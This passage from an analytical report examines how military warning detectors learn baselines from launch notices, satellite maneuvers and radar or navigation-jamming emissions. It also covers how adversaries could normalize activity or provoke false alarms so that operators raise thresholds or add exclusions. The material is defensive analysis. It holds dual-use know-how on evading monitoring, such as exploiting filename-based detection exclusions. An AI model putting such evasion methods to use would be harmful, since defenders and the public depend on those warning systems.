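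The United States had already stopped telling Russia where U.S. missiles and launchers were under New START in June 2023, in response to what it called Russian violations, according to Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023). It also stopped sharing telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. For strategic warning, the loss of location notices probably matters more, because a record of where launchers are supposed to be would help an analyst explain an empty garrison. The surviving agreements cover launches and one exercise a year, so analysts now have no such record for most movements of launchers and submarines.

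In May 2026, France, Britain and the United States called for talks that could include a new notification mechanism for missile and space launches, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*. Such a mechanism would add information about launches but would not by itself replace the lost information about where forces are in peacetime.

### Notice as a label and as cover

Advance notice of a test launch or exercise could give a learned detector a label for the data before it arrives. Suppose the imaginary missile base, which usually has 20 launchers in the field, sends out 60 during two announced exercise weeks a year. Unlabeled, those weeks raise the yearly average to about 21.5. If the notices were used to label them, an analyst could leave them out and keep the average at 20, or build a separate baseline for exercises. No public source cited here describes a warning system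 that does this.

Labeling exercises becomes dangerous if operators ignore all alerts during the two announced weeks. Those weeks make up less than 4 percent of the year, but the adversary chooses the dates of both the exercise and the attack, so it could attack during one of them. A separate baseline for exercises would contain only two observations a year, both supplied by the adversary, which could raise the baseline by making each exercise somewhat larger than the last.

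A notice is more useful as a prediction that the observer can check. If a state announces 30 launchers and 60 leave the base, the difference is suspicious even if 60 have gone out before. The same applies if units appear outside the announced area or stay after the announced end, as Russian forces did in Belarus in February 2022. This check depends on how detailed the notice is, because a state that announces a large area, a long period and no numbers will seldom contradict its notice.

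A state could use launch notices to create cover with little effort. Each notice is valid for four days under the 1988 agreement, so a state that sent one every week could keep a launch period open for 208 days a year, and it could cancel every launch without saying so. The other side would probably notice such an odd pattern, and the cover would extend only to launches from the declared area toward the declared impact area. The India-Pakistan agreement allows several launches within one five-day period, which Alberque and colleagues say can deepen fears of a test combined with a surprise attack.

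A notice also does not show that a launch is harmless. In November 2024 Russia notified the United States before it fired an Oreshnik ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice reduced the risk that Washington would mistake the launch for a nuclear attack, but the missile still hit a real target. If analysts recorded every announced launch as a test, they would have mislabeled this strike in the training data.

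Officers can also mistake a harmless launch for an attack when a launch notice does not reach them. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine, although Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier. A detector that learned from announcements would likewise depend on someone passing each one, before the launch, from a foreign ministry to the people who maintain the training data.

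## What could satellite maneuvers and electronic emissions teach a warning system?

The agreements on announcing missile launches do not require a state to announce what its satellites do in orbit. Other states can still track those satellites and record the state's radar and radio signals, and a warning system could build baselines from both. Researchers have trained detectors on public orbital data, and outside observers have documented many close approaches between rival powers' satellites. No source cited here documents a state using satellites or transmissions to shape a military detector's baseline, so any account of how that might work is an inference.

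### From orbits to a pattern of life

Radars and telescopes measure a satellite's position from time to time, and software fits an orbit to the measurements. The US military publishes many of these orbits in an online catalog, which lists each orbit's size, shape and tilt and the satellite's place along it. If an orbit changes in a way that gravity and air drag cannot explain, the satellite has probably fired its engine. A satellite's pattern of life is its usual sequence of these maneuvers.

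The pattern is simplest in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers above the equator, where a satellite circles once a day and so stays over the same spot on the ground. The gravity of the Sun and Moon slowly pulls the satellite out of position, and its operator corrects this with small, regular burns called station-keeping. Geostationary satellites usually stay at one spot for years, according to the online magazine The Space Review.

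*Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 competition to recognize satellite behaviors automatically. Each of its 2,402 records covered six months of a geostationary satellite's motion. Entrants had to find when the satellite began to drift, adjusted its drift or resumed station-keeping, and what kind of engine it used. The orbit can reveal the engine type because it affects how often a satellite corrects its position. Horizons 3E, which has electric propulsion, does so twice a day, while Galaxy 17, which burns chemical fuel, does so every week or two.

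The winning team scored 0.95 on the public test and 0.81 on the final test, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed events more than false detections. Only 402 of the records came from real satellites, and the organizers put 372 of these in the final test, so the models trained almost entirely on simulations. The models also only identified behaviors, so a warning system would still have to judge whether a behavior was unusual for that satellite.

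### Baselines for 2,544 Russian objects

Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, looked for unusual behavior before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They trained a separate autoencoder, a neural network trained to reconstruct its input, for each of 2,544 Russian objects in the public catalog, using data from August 2017 to August 2021. They counted a large reconstruction error in any part of the orbit as an anomaly.

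| Period | Share of observations flagged |
|---|---|
| February to August 2021 | 0.19% |
| August 2021 to the invasion | 3.01% |
| Two years after the invasion | 27.83% |

Kurtenbach and colleagues interpret the rise as a change in Russian space operations before and during the war. However, the 0.19 percent comes from months in the training data. Neural networks usually reconstruct data they have trained on better than new data, so the rate would probably have risen once the training data ended, even in peacetime. The monthly count did jump at that point, from 671 anomalies in August 2021 to 4,297 in September.

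The continued rise after the invasion is also consistent with a baseline that was going out of date. Orbits change slowly even without maneuvers, and these models were not updated after training. Russia had only around 200 working satellites at the time, so most of the 2,544 objects were probably derelict and could not have taken part in any preparations. One cluster of anomalies came mainly from a small university satellite that was orbiting faster and faster in early 2022, as satellites do when air drag lowers them toward reentry. A fairer test would end the training data in an earlier year and check whether the models raised as many alerts over the next six months, when there was no invasion.

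Retraining on newer data would reduce this kind of false alarm, but it would also lead the models to treat wartime behavior as normal. A detector retrained on data from 2022 to 2024 would compare Russia's next preparations with its behavior during two years of war.

### Detecting an approach between two satellites

A model of one satellite can easily miss an approach, because the threatened satellite may do nothing. *PairWatch* (Kwon and Yoon, 2026) describes a detector that instead examines pairs of satellites for an approach followed by a retreat. For each pair, it uses 14 days of hourly data on how fast the distance between the satellites is changing, how fast they move relative to each other, and the angle between their orbits.

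PairWatch was tested on 11 documented episodes involving Russian inspector satellites between 2017 and 2020, along with simulated approaches and harmless pairs. The main measure is the chance that the detector scores a random approach higher than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the real approaches, PairWatch scored 0.874. A standard method that examines one satellite at a time scored 0.228, because it tended to rate routine station-keeping as more suspicious than a real inspection.

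PairWatch ranked all 11 approaches above every harmless example of routine maneuvers, satellites in similar orbits, and neighbors in the Starlink constellation, but by a margin of only 0.010. Kwon and Yoon resampled the data 1,000 times, found the same separation every time, and concluded that it was not an artifact of the small sample. But resampling could not have produced any other result, because if every approach in a sample scores above every harmless case, the same is true of any selection from that sample. Only new approaches could show whether the separation is real. The one they tried, a Chinese satellite's approach to a dead Chinese navigation satellite, did score above those harmless cases.

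PairWatch scored about 0.60, little better than guessing, on TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two German radar satellites that fly in formation and come within 120 meters of each other. Motion alone does not distinguish such a formation from an inspection, and Kwon and Yoon argue that only the mission's purpose does. But a detector could also use the catalog's ownership records to tell a German pair from a Russian satellite beside an American one.

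They deliberately did not give the detector the distance between satellites. They note that an adversary can wait at a distance that is normal for friendly satellites before it moves in. A detector that relied on distance would then either miss the waiting satellite or raise an alert for every pair that flies close together.

### How often satellites approach one another

Close approaches between satellites are now common enough to give a warning system plenty of training data. Since its launch in 2014, Russia's first Luch satellite has parked near more than two dozen commercial communications satellites for weeks or months at a time, typically about 70 kilometers away, according to The Space Review. The newer Luch-2 stayed an average of 20 kilometers from the communications satellite Intelsat 10-02 between June 2024 and February 2025, according to tracking in Kratos' *Update on Luch Olymp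 2*. RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026) identifies the Luch satellites as listening posts, because a satellite sent to photograph others would leave once it had its pictures.

The United States makes similar approaches. Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024) cites Russian tracking data showing that the American GSSAP inspection satellites had made hundreds of maneuvers since 2014 and approached more than a dozen working satellites. A Chinese paper reported at least 14 approaches to six Chinese satellites. When one of the American satellites approached two new Chinese satellites in January 2022, the Chinese satellites moved off in opposite directions, and one apparently got into position to photograph the American satellite. The target of an approach can therefore also change the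 pattern of maneuvers.

China's TJS-3 satellite has stopped within a couple of hundred kilometers of American satellites, according to Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024). But *New Rhythms in GEO*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found only nine highly active satellites among 109 Chinese satellites in geostationary orbit. The frequent moves of those nine would look strange against a baseline built from all 109, but ordinary if each satellite had its own baseline.

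Governments may make these visits for several reasons, including espionage, inspection and practice for repairs. *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* (Samson, 2026) finds no strong public evidence that links the Chinese missions to confirmed tests or deployment of anti-satellite weapons. Repeated visits could get observers used to approaches, although no source cited here documents an intention to do so.

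### What a habit of visits could hide

Russia's Cosmos 2558 shows that a satellite can change its behavior after years of following a familiar pattern. After its launch in August 2022, it shadowed USA 326, an American imaging satellite, and periodically came within 60 to 70 kilometers of it, according to the Secure World Foundation. In June 2025, it released a smaller object that moved closer to the American satellite, according to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. A US Space Force general said she believed the object was a weapon designed to destroy a satellite by hitting it, though she said it might also take pictures.

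A detector trained on those three years would probably have treated another pass at 65 kilometers as ordinary. It would have had no past behavior to compare the released object with. An adversary using a habit as cover would therefore do best to keep everything familiar until the last possible moment, and closer habitual visits would let it wait longer. The table gives rough times to reach a target, ignoring the way orbits bend the path. The figure of 27 meters per second is the speed at which another Russian satellite released a possible projectile in 2017, according to The Space Review.

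| Starting distance | At 1 meter per second | At 27 meters per second |
|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 2.3 days | 2 hours |
| 70 km | 19 hours | 43 minutes |
| 20 km | 5.6 hours | 12 minutes |
| 1 km | 17 minutes | 37 seconds |

Kurtenbach and colleagues' data contain, on average, one observation of each object about every 13 hours. A satellite could cover the last 20 kilometers at either speed before the next observation. Military sensors presumably track important satellites more closely. Even so, a satellite that habitually parks nearby leaves the defender less time to react, whether or not the habit misleads a detector.

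Distance therefore stays informative no matter how many times a satellite has visited, because it limits how soon an attack could come. Distance is weaker evidence of intent. The Secure World Foundation notes that satellites often share a geostationary position within tens of kilometers of each other, though they rarely come within 1 kilometer.

A high closing speed is also evidence against an inspection, because an inspector has little reason to approach its target quickly, but a low speed doesn't show that the approach is harmless. Kwon and Yoon tested a simple rule that looks for large swings in closing speed, and on real approaches it scored 0.380, worse than guessing. Inspectors match their target's orbit so closely that the distance between them changes less abruptly than the distance between many harmless pairs of satellites.

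Samson's *RPO Activities* (2026) argues that delta-V, the change in speed a satellite's engine must produce to make the approach, often matters more than distance. In geostationary orbit, a change of about 3 meters per second makes a satellite drift by one degree of longitude a day, and a similar burn stops it, so a satellite can tour the belt on little fuel. In low orbit, a few hundred kilometers up, tilting the plane of an orbit by one degree takes about 130 meters per second. In May 2026 four Russian military satellites moved into the same orbital plane as ICEYE-X36, a Finnish company's radar satellite whose images help Ukraine. *Checkmate?*, an analysis for the Royal United Services Institute in London, treats the high fuel use as a sign that the move was deliberate and warns that a close approach could follow with little notice. Few states could spare the fuel to repeat such a maneuver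 often enough to make it look routine.

The number of satellites approached at once may be the hardest thing for an adversary to disguise. Suppose a state has ten important satellites and each has a foreign visitor nearby on one day in ten. If the visits are independent, five or more satellites will have visitors on the same day only about once in 600 days. A detector that scores each satellite separately would flag nothing, because each visit is normal by itself. The adversary could make simultaneous visits part of the baseline only by building more inspector satellites and sending them out together, which would probably cause alarm the first time.

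An attack on a few satellites could blind a nuclear warning system. Hersman and colleagues note that American early-warning satellites also support conventional operations, and that some Chinese experts have argued for acting against them in a conventional war. If China did so, the United States might believe that a nuclear strike was about to follow. A detector could miss a real attack if it treated simultaneous approaches to several satellites as routine, but an oversensitive one could flag an inspection as the start of a nuclear war.

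### What emissions reveal

A receiver that picks up a radar signal can record its frequency, pulse length, the interval between pulses, the direction and the time. Several receivers together can locate the transmitter. Software can group the pulses that seem to come from one radar and keep a history of when, where and how that radar transmits. A detector can use any of the methods described earlier, such as comparing a new week with the average week or with the most similar stored week. The most useful military recordings are secret, and no public source cited here describes a working military detector of this kind.

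An air-defense radar might transmit on two frequencies during working hours on weekdays. A third frequency, a night of transmissions or a week of silence would all depart from its baseline. If the crew trained at night twice a week for a year, night transmissions would become normal. Silence would be even easier to make normal, since the crew only has to switch the radar off, but the radar provides no protection while it is off.

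One strong reason for a state not to rehearse everything is that its opponent can record the rehearsals and learn from them. Prothmann and colleagues describe another challenge, in which neural networks had to recover a radio message obscured by interference. For some kinds of interference, even the organizers had only recordings and did not know how the interfering signal was constructed. In one test, the message was about 60 times weaker than the interference and noise combined. The best network got roughly one bit in 1,000 wrong, while the better of two standard methods got at least one in ten wrong. The experiment concerned communications, not warning, but it suggests that a jammer heard often in peacetime would be easier to filter out in war.

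Armed forces therefore keep some radar and jamming modes in reserve. These modes will look new to a detector when they are first used, however many exercises came before. Rehearsing them would reveal how they work.

### Navigation interference around the Baltic

Interference with satellite navigation has become routine around the Baltic Sea. Jamming drowns out the weak signals from navigation satellites such as GPS, and spoofing replaces them with false ones, so a receiver calculates the wrong position or time. CSIS's *Space Threat Assessment 2025* describes a continuing trend of widespread jamming and spoofing in and near Russia. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, updated in July 2026, attributes continuing attacks on GPS across Europe to Russia and notes that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, has called them "extremely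 worrisome and unacceptable".

Pilots reported 55 interference incidents to the Swedish Transport Agency in 2023 and 733 between January and late August 2025, an increase from about one a week to three a day. Some of the rise may reflect greater awareness among pilots. The count could also understate the rise, because pilots who have grown used to interference may stop reporting it. Automatic measurements avoid this problem, since many aircraft continuously broadcast how accurate their position is.

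Airlines and airports have had to adjust to interference with satellite navigation. Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, in Estonia, for about a month in spring 2024 after interference forced two flights to turn back. The airport's landing procedures depended on satellite navigation, and flights resumed once it had a procedure that didn't. The new procedure made the interference less harmful without requiring anyone to ignore it.

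Russia may be jamming satellite navigation to protect its bases and ports from Ukrainian drones, many of which rely on it, or to put pressure on its neighbors. No source cited here documents a plan to get anyone used to the jamming, but the effect on a baseline would be the same whatever the motive. A detector trained on the Swedish reports from 2023 would have raised alerts almost daily in 2025, while one retrained on the 2025 reports would treat three a day as normal. If Russia then jammed navigation before an attack, the jamming might not stand out, as happened with the jamming of British radar in the Channel in 1942. The jamming would be more noticeable if it covered a new area, reached much higher power or also affected military radars and communications.

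### How the two kinds of data compare

Radar emissions produce far more data than orbits do. A radar can send 1,000 pulses a second, while the public catalog gives roughly two observations of a satellite a day. But a million pulses from one training session all result from a single decision to switch the radar on. The number of sessions therefore matters more than the number of pulses for learning when a state usually acts. Both data streams may contain only a few hundred useful examples a year.

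| | Satellite maneuvers | Radar, radio and jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | Mostly the satellite's owner, although the target can also move | The transmitter's owner, mixed with other users of the same frequencies |
| Ability to hide | Poor, because others can track the orbit | Good, because a transmitter can stay silent |
| Main cost of repetition | Fuel, which shortens the satellite's life | Power and crew time, and giving recordings to the opponent |
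| Hardest feature to make routine | Approaching many satellites at once | Using modes reserved for war |

In both cases the watched state supplies nearly all the data about its own equipment, so it doesn't face the limit on shaping the baseline that an attacker with only a small share of the data would. A detector of navigation interference is different because other states, criminals and faulty equipment can also disrupt signals. These other sources dilute any one state's influence on the baseline but make it harder to tell who has changed it.

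Jamming is probably the easiest of these activities to repeat, since a ground transmitter can run every day for years. A satellite has a fixed supply of fuel for maneuvering unless another spacecraft refuels it. Two American satellites tested refueling in low orbit in 2007. In the second half of 2025, the Chinese satellites SJ-21 and SJ-25 docked and separated in geostationary orbit. The Secure World Foundation describes this as a probable refueling, which would be the first in that orbit, but China has not confirmed it. If refueling becomes routine, states could repeat close approaches many more times.

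## How do provoked false alarms weaken warning?

An adversary can also repeat an activity to set off a detector. If alerts keep coming and no attack follows, warning can weaken in several ways. The people who receive the alerts may respond more slowly or less fully, which is called alarm fatigue. Operators may raise the detector's threshold, so that it misses more. The aircraft, crews and analysts that respond to the alerts may also wear out, even if everyone still takes each one seriously.

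These effects need separate evidence because fixing one can worsen another. For example, raising the alarm threshold spares tired crews but makes the system miss more real threats. Most evidence on how people respond to false alarms comes from laboratories, air traffic control, weather warnings and computer security. Taiwan's response to Chinese flights, however, is a documented military case of exhausted responders.

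### How false alarms dilute real ones

Suppose a rival is really preparing an attack on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. A detector catches 95 percent of real preparations and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of other days. The share of its alerts that are real is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0094,$$

or about 0.94 percent. Roughly one alert in 106 is real, although the detector makes few mistakes on any given day.

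If the rival provokes enough alerts to raise false alarms from 1 percent of days to 10 percent, the share of alerts that reflect real preparations falls to about 0.095 percent, or one in 1,050. The detector still catches 95 percent of real preparations, but each alert is about a tenth as informative as before.

People easily overlook how much the rarity of genuine attacks matters, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security research, describes this rarity as a lasting cause of alarm fatigue.

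A watcher who responds less after many false alarms, such as Egypt's repeated mobilizations, may therefore be reasoning correctly. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of attack exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If dispersing a bomber force costs $1 million, doing so on every alert is worthwhile if it would save at least $106 million in a real attack in the first case, or about $1.05 billion in the second. A nuclear attack would cause losses far greater than either sum, so ignoring the alerts would still be a mistake. But the second case brings about 36 alerts a year, and few governments could afford a major precaution for each one. Israel found even the single heightened alert of spring 1973 costly. A precaution may also alarm the rival.

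The calculation assumes that provoked alerts look the same as real ones. If the rival can provoke only one kind, such as alerts about aircraft near a border, watchers can discount those and keep their confidence in the rest.

### What a higher threshold costs

Operators can also get rid of false alarms by making the detector less sensitive. Suppose its readings on ordinary days follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false alarm on 1 percent of those days. Readings during real preparations follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation around 3.975, so 95 percent of them exceed the threshold.

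On one day in eleven, the rival stages a small display that produces a reading of exactly 3. False alarms now occur on 10 percent of days. The operators respond by raising the threshold to 3.5, so the displays no longer trigger alarms. But the new threshold is only 0.475 below the average reading for real preparations, so the detector now catches about 68 percent of them.

| | Days with a false alarm | Real preparations detected | Share of alerts that are real |
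|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2.33, no displays | 1% | 95% | 0.94% |
| Threshold 2.33, with displays | 10% | 95% | 0.095% |
| Threshold 3.5, with displays | 0.02% | 68% | 24% |

At the higher threshold a false alarm occurs about once in 13 years, and nearly a quarter of alerts are real, so watchers would again have good reason to believe them. But the detector would miss 32 percent of real preparations instead of 5 percent. Operators would notice the drop in alarms immediately but might not discover the misses until an attack.

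Records from computer security suggest that changes made to reduce false alarms tend to last. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (*The Exclusion Ratchet*, 2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting signs of intruders in computer logs. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a circumstance in which the rule no longer raises an alert. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7 percent of exclusions were still in force three years later.

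One of these rules looks for programs that access the part of Windows memory from which intruders steal passwords. In November 2021 a maintainer stopped a false alarm by adding one line to the rule's list of harmless programs. The rule then ignored anything that matched that line. Removing such an exclusion takes more work than adding it, because someone has to find out why it was there and whether the reason still holds.

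Even without special access to the computer, an intruder could exploit 64.1 percent of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by giving a program a suitable filename. Exclusions from rules that were the collection's only protection against a particular method of attack lasted about as long as other exclusions, so maintainers do not seem to have reviewed the riskiest ones first.

Some of these exclusions should probably last, since a harmless program usually stays harmless. The collection also shows only what its maintainers published, and organizations may configure their own copies differently. Nobody is known to have provoked these false alarms on purpose, but an adversary that did so and caused an exclusion could expect it to remain for years and would know roughly what it covered. A military equivalent might be a decision to ignore night movements at a base that often trains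 at night.

Intruders have deliberately set off alarms too. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes alert flooding, in which an attacker tries to overwhelm the detector or the analyst with traffic that imitates intrusions. Automated tools called Stick and Snot made this so easy that the developers of Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, changed their program to resist them. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* calls an adversary who does no direct damage but keeps setting off alarms a "Nuisance". Administrators may then ignore the alarms or switch them off, leaving an opening for a different attack.

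### Do people stop responding?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran some of the best-known experiments on false alarms and published them in a 1984 book. He warned volunteers to expect something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, and then cancelled it. When he repeated the warning, they showed less fear. Later experiments added protective actions and other tasks, and Breznitz considered the effect strong and reliable. But a trained officer may follow a procedure without feeling afraid, so reduced fear does not prove that the response will be weaker.

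Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured how people responded to alarms. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. Some students worked alone, and others had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert.

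| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Failures it missed | Response time after a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s without an alert |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with a perfect aid, and were slower even than students with no aid. Yet they eventually agreed with 93 percent of the true alerts. Dixon and colleagues think the students were checking the gauge before they pressed the key.

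The students whose aid gave false alarms also tracked the target poorly while the aid was silent. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or no aid. Dixon and colleagues had expected this, because earlier studies suggested that false alarms make people watch the gauge even between alerts. False alarms reduced what psychologists call compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and reliance (carrying on with other work when it does not).

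Higher stakes may make people check more. Wiczorek and Meyer varied the level of risk in an experiment and found that people with an alarm system prone to false alarms checked for themselves more often when the risk was high, whether or not an alarm had sounded. False alarms might therefore waste a nuclear watch officer's time and attention more than they lead the officer to ignore warnings, although nobody in either experiment faced a decision like a watch officer's.

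The students' aid also differed from a warning system in how often its alerts were real. It gave 40 true alerts and 32 false ones, so 56 percent were real, compared with only about 0.1 percent in the example with provoked alarms. Each group had only eight students, and Dixon and colleagues told them beforehand which kind of error to expect.

### Controllers, road crews and tornado warnings

False alarms do not seem to have the same effect on air traffic controllers. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues analyzed 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close together. Of these alerts, 45 percent were false, and the rate varied between centers from 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded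 to them more slowly.

Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, since they were already watching both aircraft on radar. The alert was a backup to their own judgment. The team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found that aircraft came too close to each other no more often at facilities with more false alerts. It covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect.

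LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, varied the false-alarm rate in an experiment about icy roads. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights, 18 of which were freezing. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt them on a freezing night cost $5,000. Most students received advice from a program that recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a set level.

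| Chance of freezing needed for advice to salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights without advice to salt | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares the students' decisions with those of students who had no advice, and a score of 1 means the advice made no difference. Students followed the advice most closely in the middle two groups, and less closely when the program had the most false alarms or the most misses. Operators who raise a threshold to win back people's trust could therefore raise it too far and lose that trust again through misses.

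Moving from the 20 percent rule to the 30 percent rule lowered the share of false advice from 64 to 60 percent, but made no significant difference to students' trust, compliance or decisions. But under the 20 percent rule, giving students the probability of freezing along with the advice raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and reduced the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night.

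The experiment covered a narrow range of false alarm rates, from 53 to 68 percent of the advice to salt. Its analysis included 354 students, far more than Dixon and colleagues had, but they could lose only imaginary money and perhaps a small cash prize.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different shares of false tornado warnings between 1986 and 2004. After accounting for other differences, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people where the share was one standard deviation higher. They did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, so something else about those places could explain part of the result.

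For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of severe weather what they had actually done. People in counties with a higher share of false warnings were less likely to take protective action. If the analysis measured that share in percentage points, as the size of its results suggests, a ten-point increase was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of acting.

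However, people in those counties did not report more false alarms after adjusting for other factors. About 65 percent of respondents rated false alarms in their area as very rare, at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. People's sense of how common false alarms were also did not predict whether they acted. This is puzzling if the effect depends on people consciously losing faith in warnings. Trainor and colleagues urge caution and also review studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no effect of false alarms.

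The results may be mixed partly because some alerts are easier to check than others. Controllers could see the aircraft for themselves, while the students in Dixon's experiment had to work out a number from an awkward gauge. Most people under a tornado warning have little time to check anything. Military watchers may be able to confirm that launchers have left a base, but not why.

In all these studies, the false alarms came from the weather, the design of a system or a plan the experimenters fixed in advance. An adversary, however, can choose when to provoke alarms, and could crowd them into the weeks before an attack.

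### When there are too many alerts to examine

False alarms can cause analysts to miss a real alert even if they trust every alert they open, because they don't have time to open them all. Suppose analysts can examine 50 alerts a day and an adversary provokes 500 false ones. If the analysts pick alerts at random, a real alert has about a 10 percent chance of being examined. Even if the detector catches 95 percent of attacks, analysts would then examine alerts for only about 9.5 percent of attacks.

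Computer security centers can receive too many alerts to investigate even without deliberate flooding. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 percent, or 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. At five minutes each, even 24,000 alerts would take 250 analysts a full eight-hour shift. Another 49 percent correctly identified the activity they were designed to find, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A military exercise would cause the same kind of alert.

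The 2026 survey on alert screening defines alarm fatigue as any of three conditions: too many unexamined alerts, too many false positives or too large a decline in decision quality. By that definition, a center with too few analysts could have alarm fatigue even if nobody had become less willing to respond. Hiring more analysts would help that center, but it would do much less for one whose analysts had stopped believing the alerts.

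*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) models an attacker who hides real attacks among a large number of feints, and a program that helps the human operator by highlighting only some alerts at a time. In the model, risk was lowest when the operator deliberately ignored a certain proportion of alerts, because constant interruptions made it harder to deal with any of them. Real operators might tire or adapt in ways this mathematical model leaves out.

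None of the computer-security studies cited here reports an experiment that deliberately flooded human analysts with false alerts, so how people would cope remains unsettled. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) relies on simulations and leaves for future work a test of alert handling with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners.

### Taiwan's scrambles

Aircraft and crews can also run short. A hypothetical squadron of 20 fighters that can each fly 200 hours a year would have 4,000 flying hours, of which its pilots might need 3,000 for training. If every alert sends up two fighters for an hour and a half, the remaining 1,000 hours cover about 333 alerts, or nearly one a day. If the squadron answers two alerts a day, scrambles take up 2,190 hours and training falls by about 40 percent, leaving it less prepared for war.

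Taiwan has faced this problem since China began flying military aircraft near the island much more often. Many of the flights enter Taiwan's air defense identification zone, an area extending beyond its airspace where it monitors approaching aircraft. The defense ministry's reports add up to about 380 Chinese military flights into the zone in 2020, about 1,700 in 2022 and more than 3,000 in 2024.

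In October 2020 Yen De-fa, then Taiwan's defense minister, told parliament that the air force had scrambled 2,972 times against Chinese aircraft so far that year. He put the cost at 25.5 billion Taiwan dollars (about US$886 million at the time), or roughly US$300,000 per scramble. The number of scrambles is much larger than the year's count of flights into Taiwan's air defense identification zone. It probably includes responses to flights elsewhere around Taiwan, and it may count each fighter separately.

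Taiwan had changed its policy by March 2021. Chang Che-ping, a deputy defense minister, told parliament that the air force had at first scrambled fighters every time, then sometimes sent slower aircraft, and eventually relied mostly on ground-based missile units to track the Chinese planes. He said the ministry had to consider the danger of a war of attrition.

The radars had correctly detected military aircraft, so these alerts were false alarms only in the sense that no attack followed. China may have had several reasons for the flights, including training, surveillance and political pressure. It is well documented that the flights strained Taiwan's air force, but not that China intended them to weaken Taiwan's warning system.

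The new policy saves flying hours and leaves more fighters ready for an attack. However, a missile crew tracking an aircraft on radar cannot see what it is carrying, and fewer Taiwanese fighters will already be in the air if a flight turns out to be hostile. Chinese aircraft may also be able to record the signals of missile radars that track them. These are inferences from what fighters and missile units can do, because Taiwan has published no comparison of how quickly it would respond under each policy.

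An air force that sends fewer fighters may be short of flying hours rather than less worried about the threat. Taiwan's forces kept tracking the Chinese flights, and in March 2025 the defense ministry told parliament that units could respond to a sudden Chinese attack without waiting for orders. Admiral Paparo also became more worried as China's exercises grew.

Watchers who are not tired can also disbelieve a warning. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, two American radar operators detected at least 50 aircraft 137 miles away. They checked their equipment, found no fault and reported the aircraft. As Nuño and Standley recount in War on the Rocks, headquarters replied that these were friendly B-17 bombers. The officers already had a harmless explanation, so extra crews would not have helped.

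To tell exhaustion from disbelief, a defender could compare how crews respond to similar alerts in busy and quiet periods. If crews respond quickly again after a rest or with more aircraft, exhaustion was probably the main problem. If they remain slow despite having plenty of time and equipment, they may have stopped believing the alerts. The defender would also need a record of every change to the detector's threshold, since crews cannot respond to alerts the detector no longer raises.

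## Would an adversary find either tactic worth the cost and risk?

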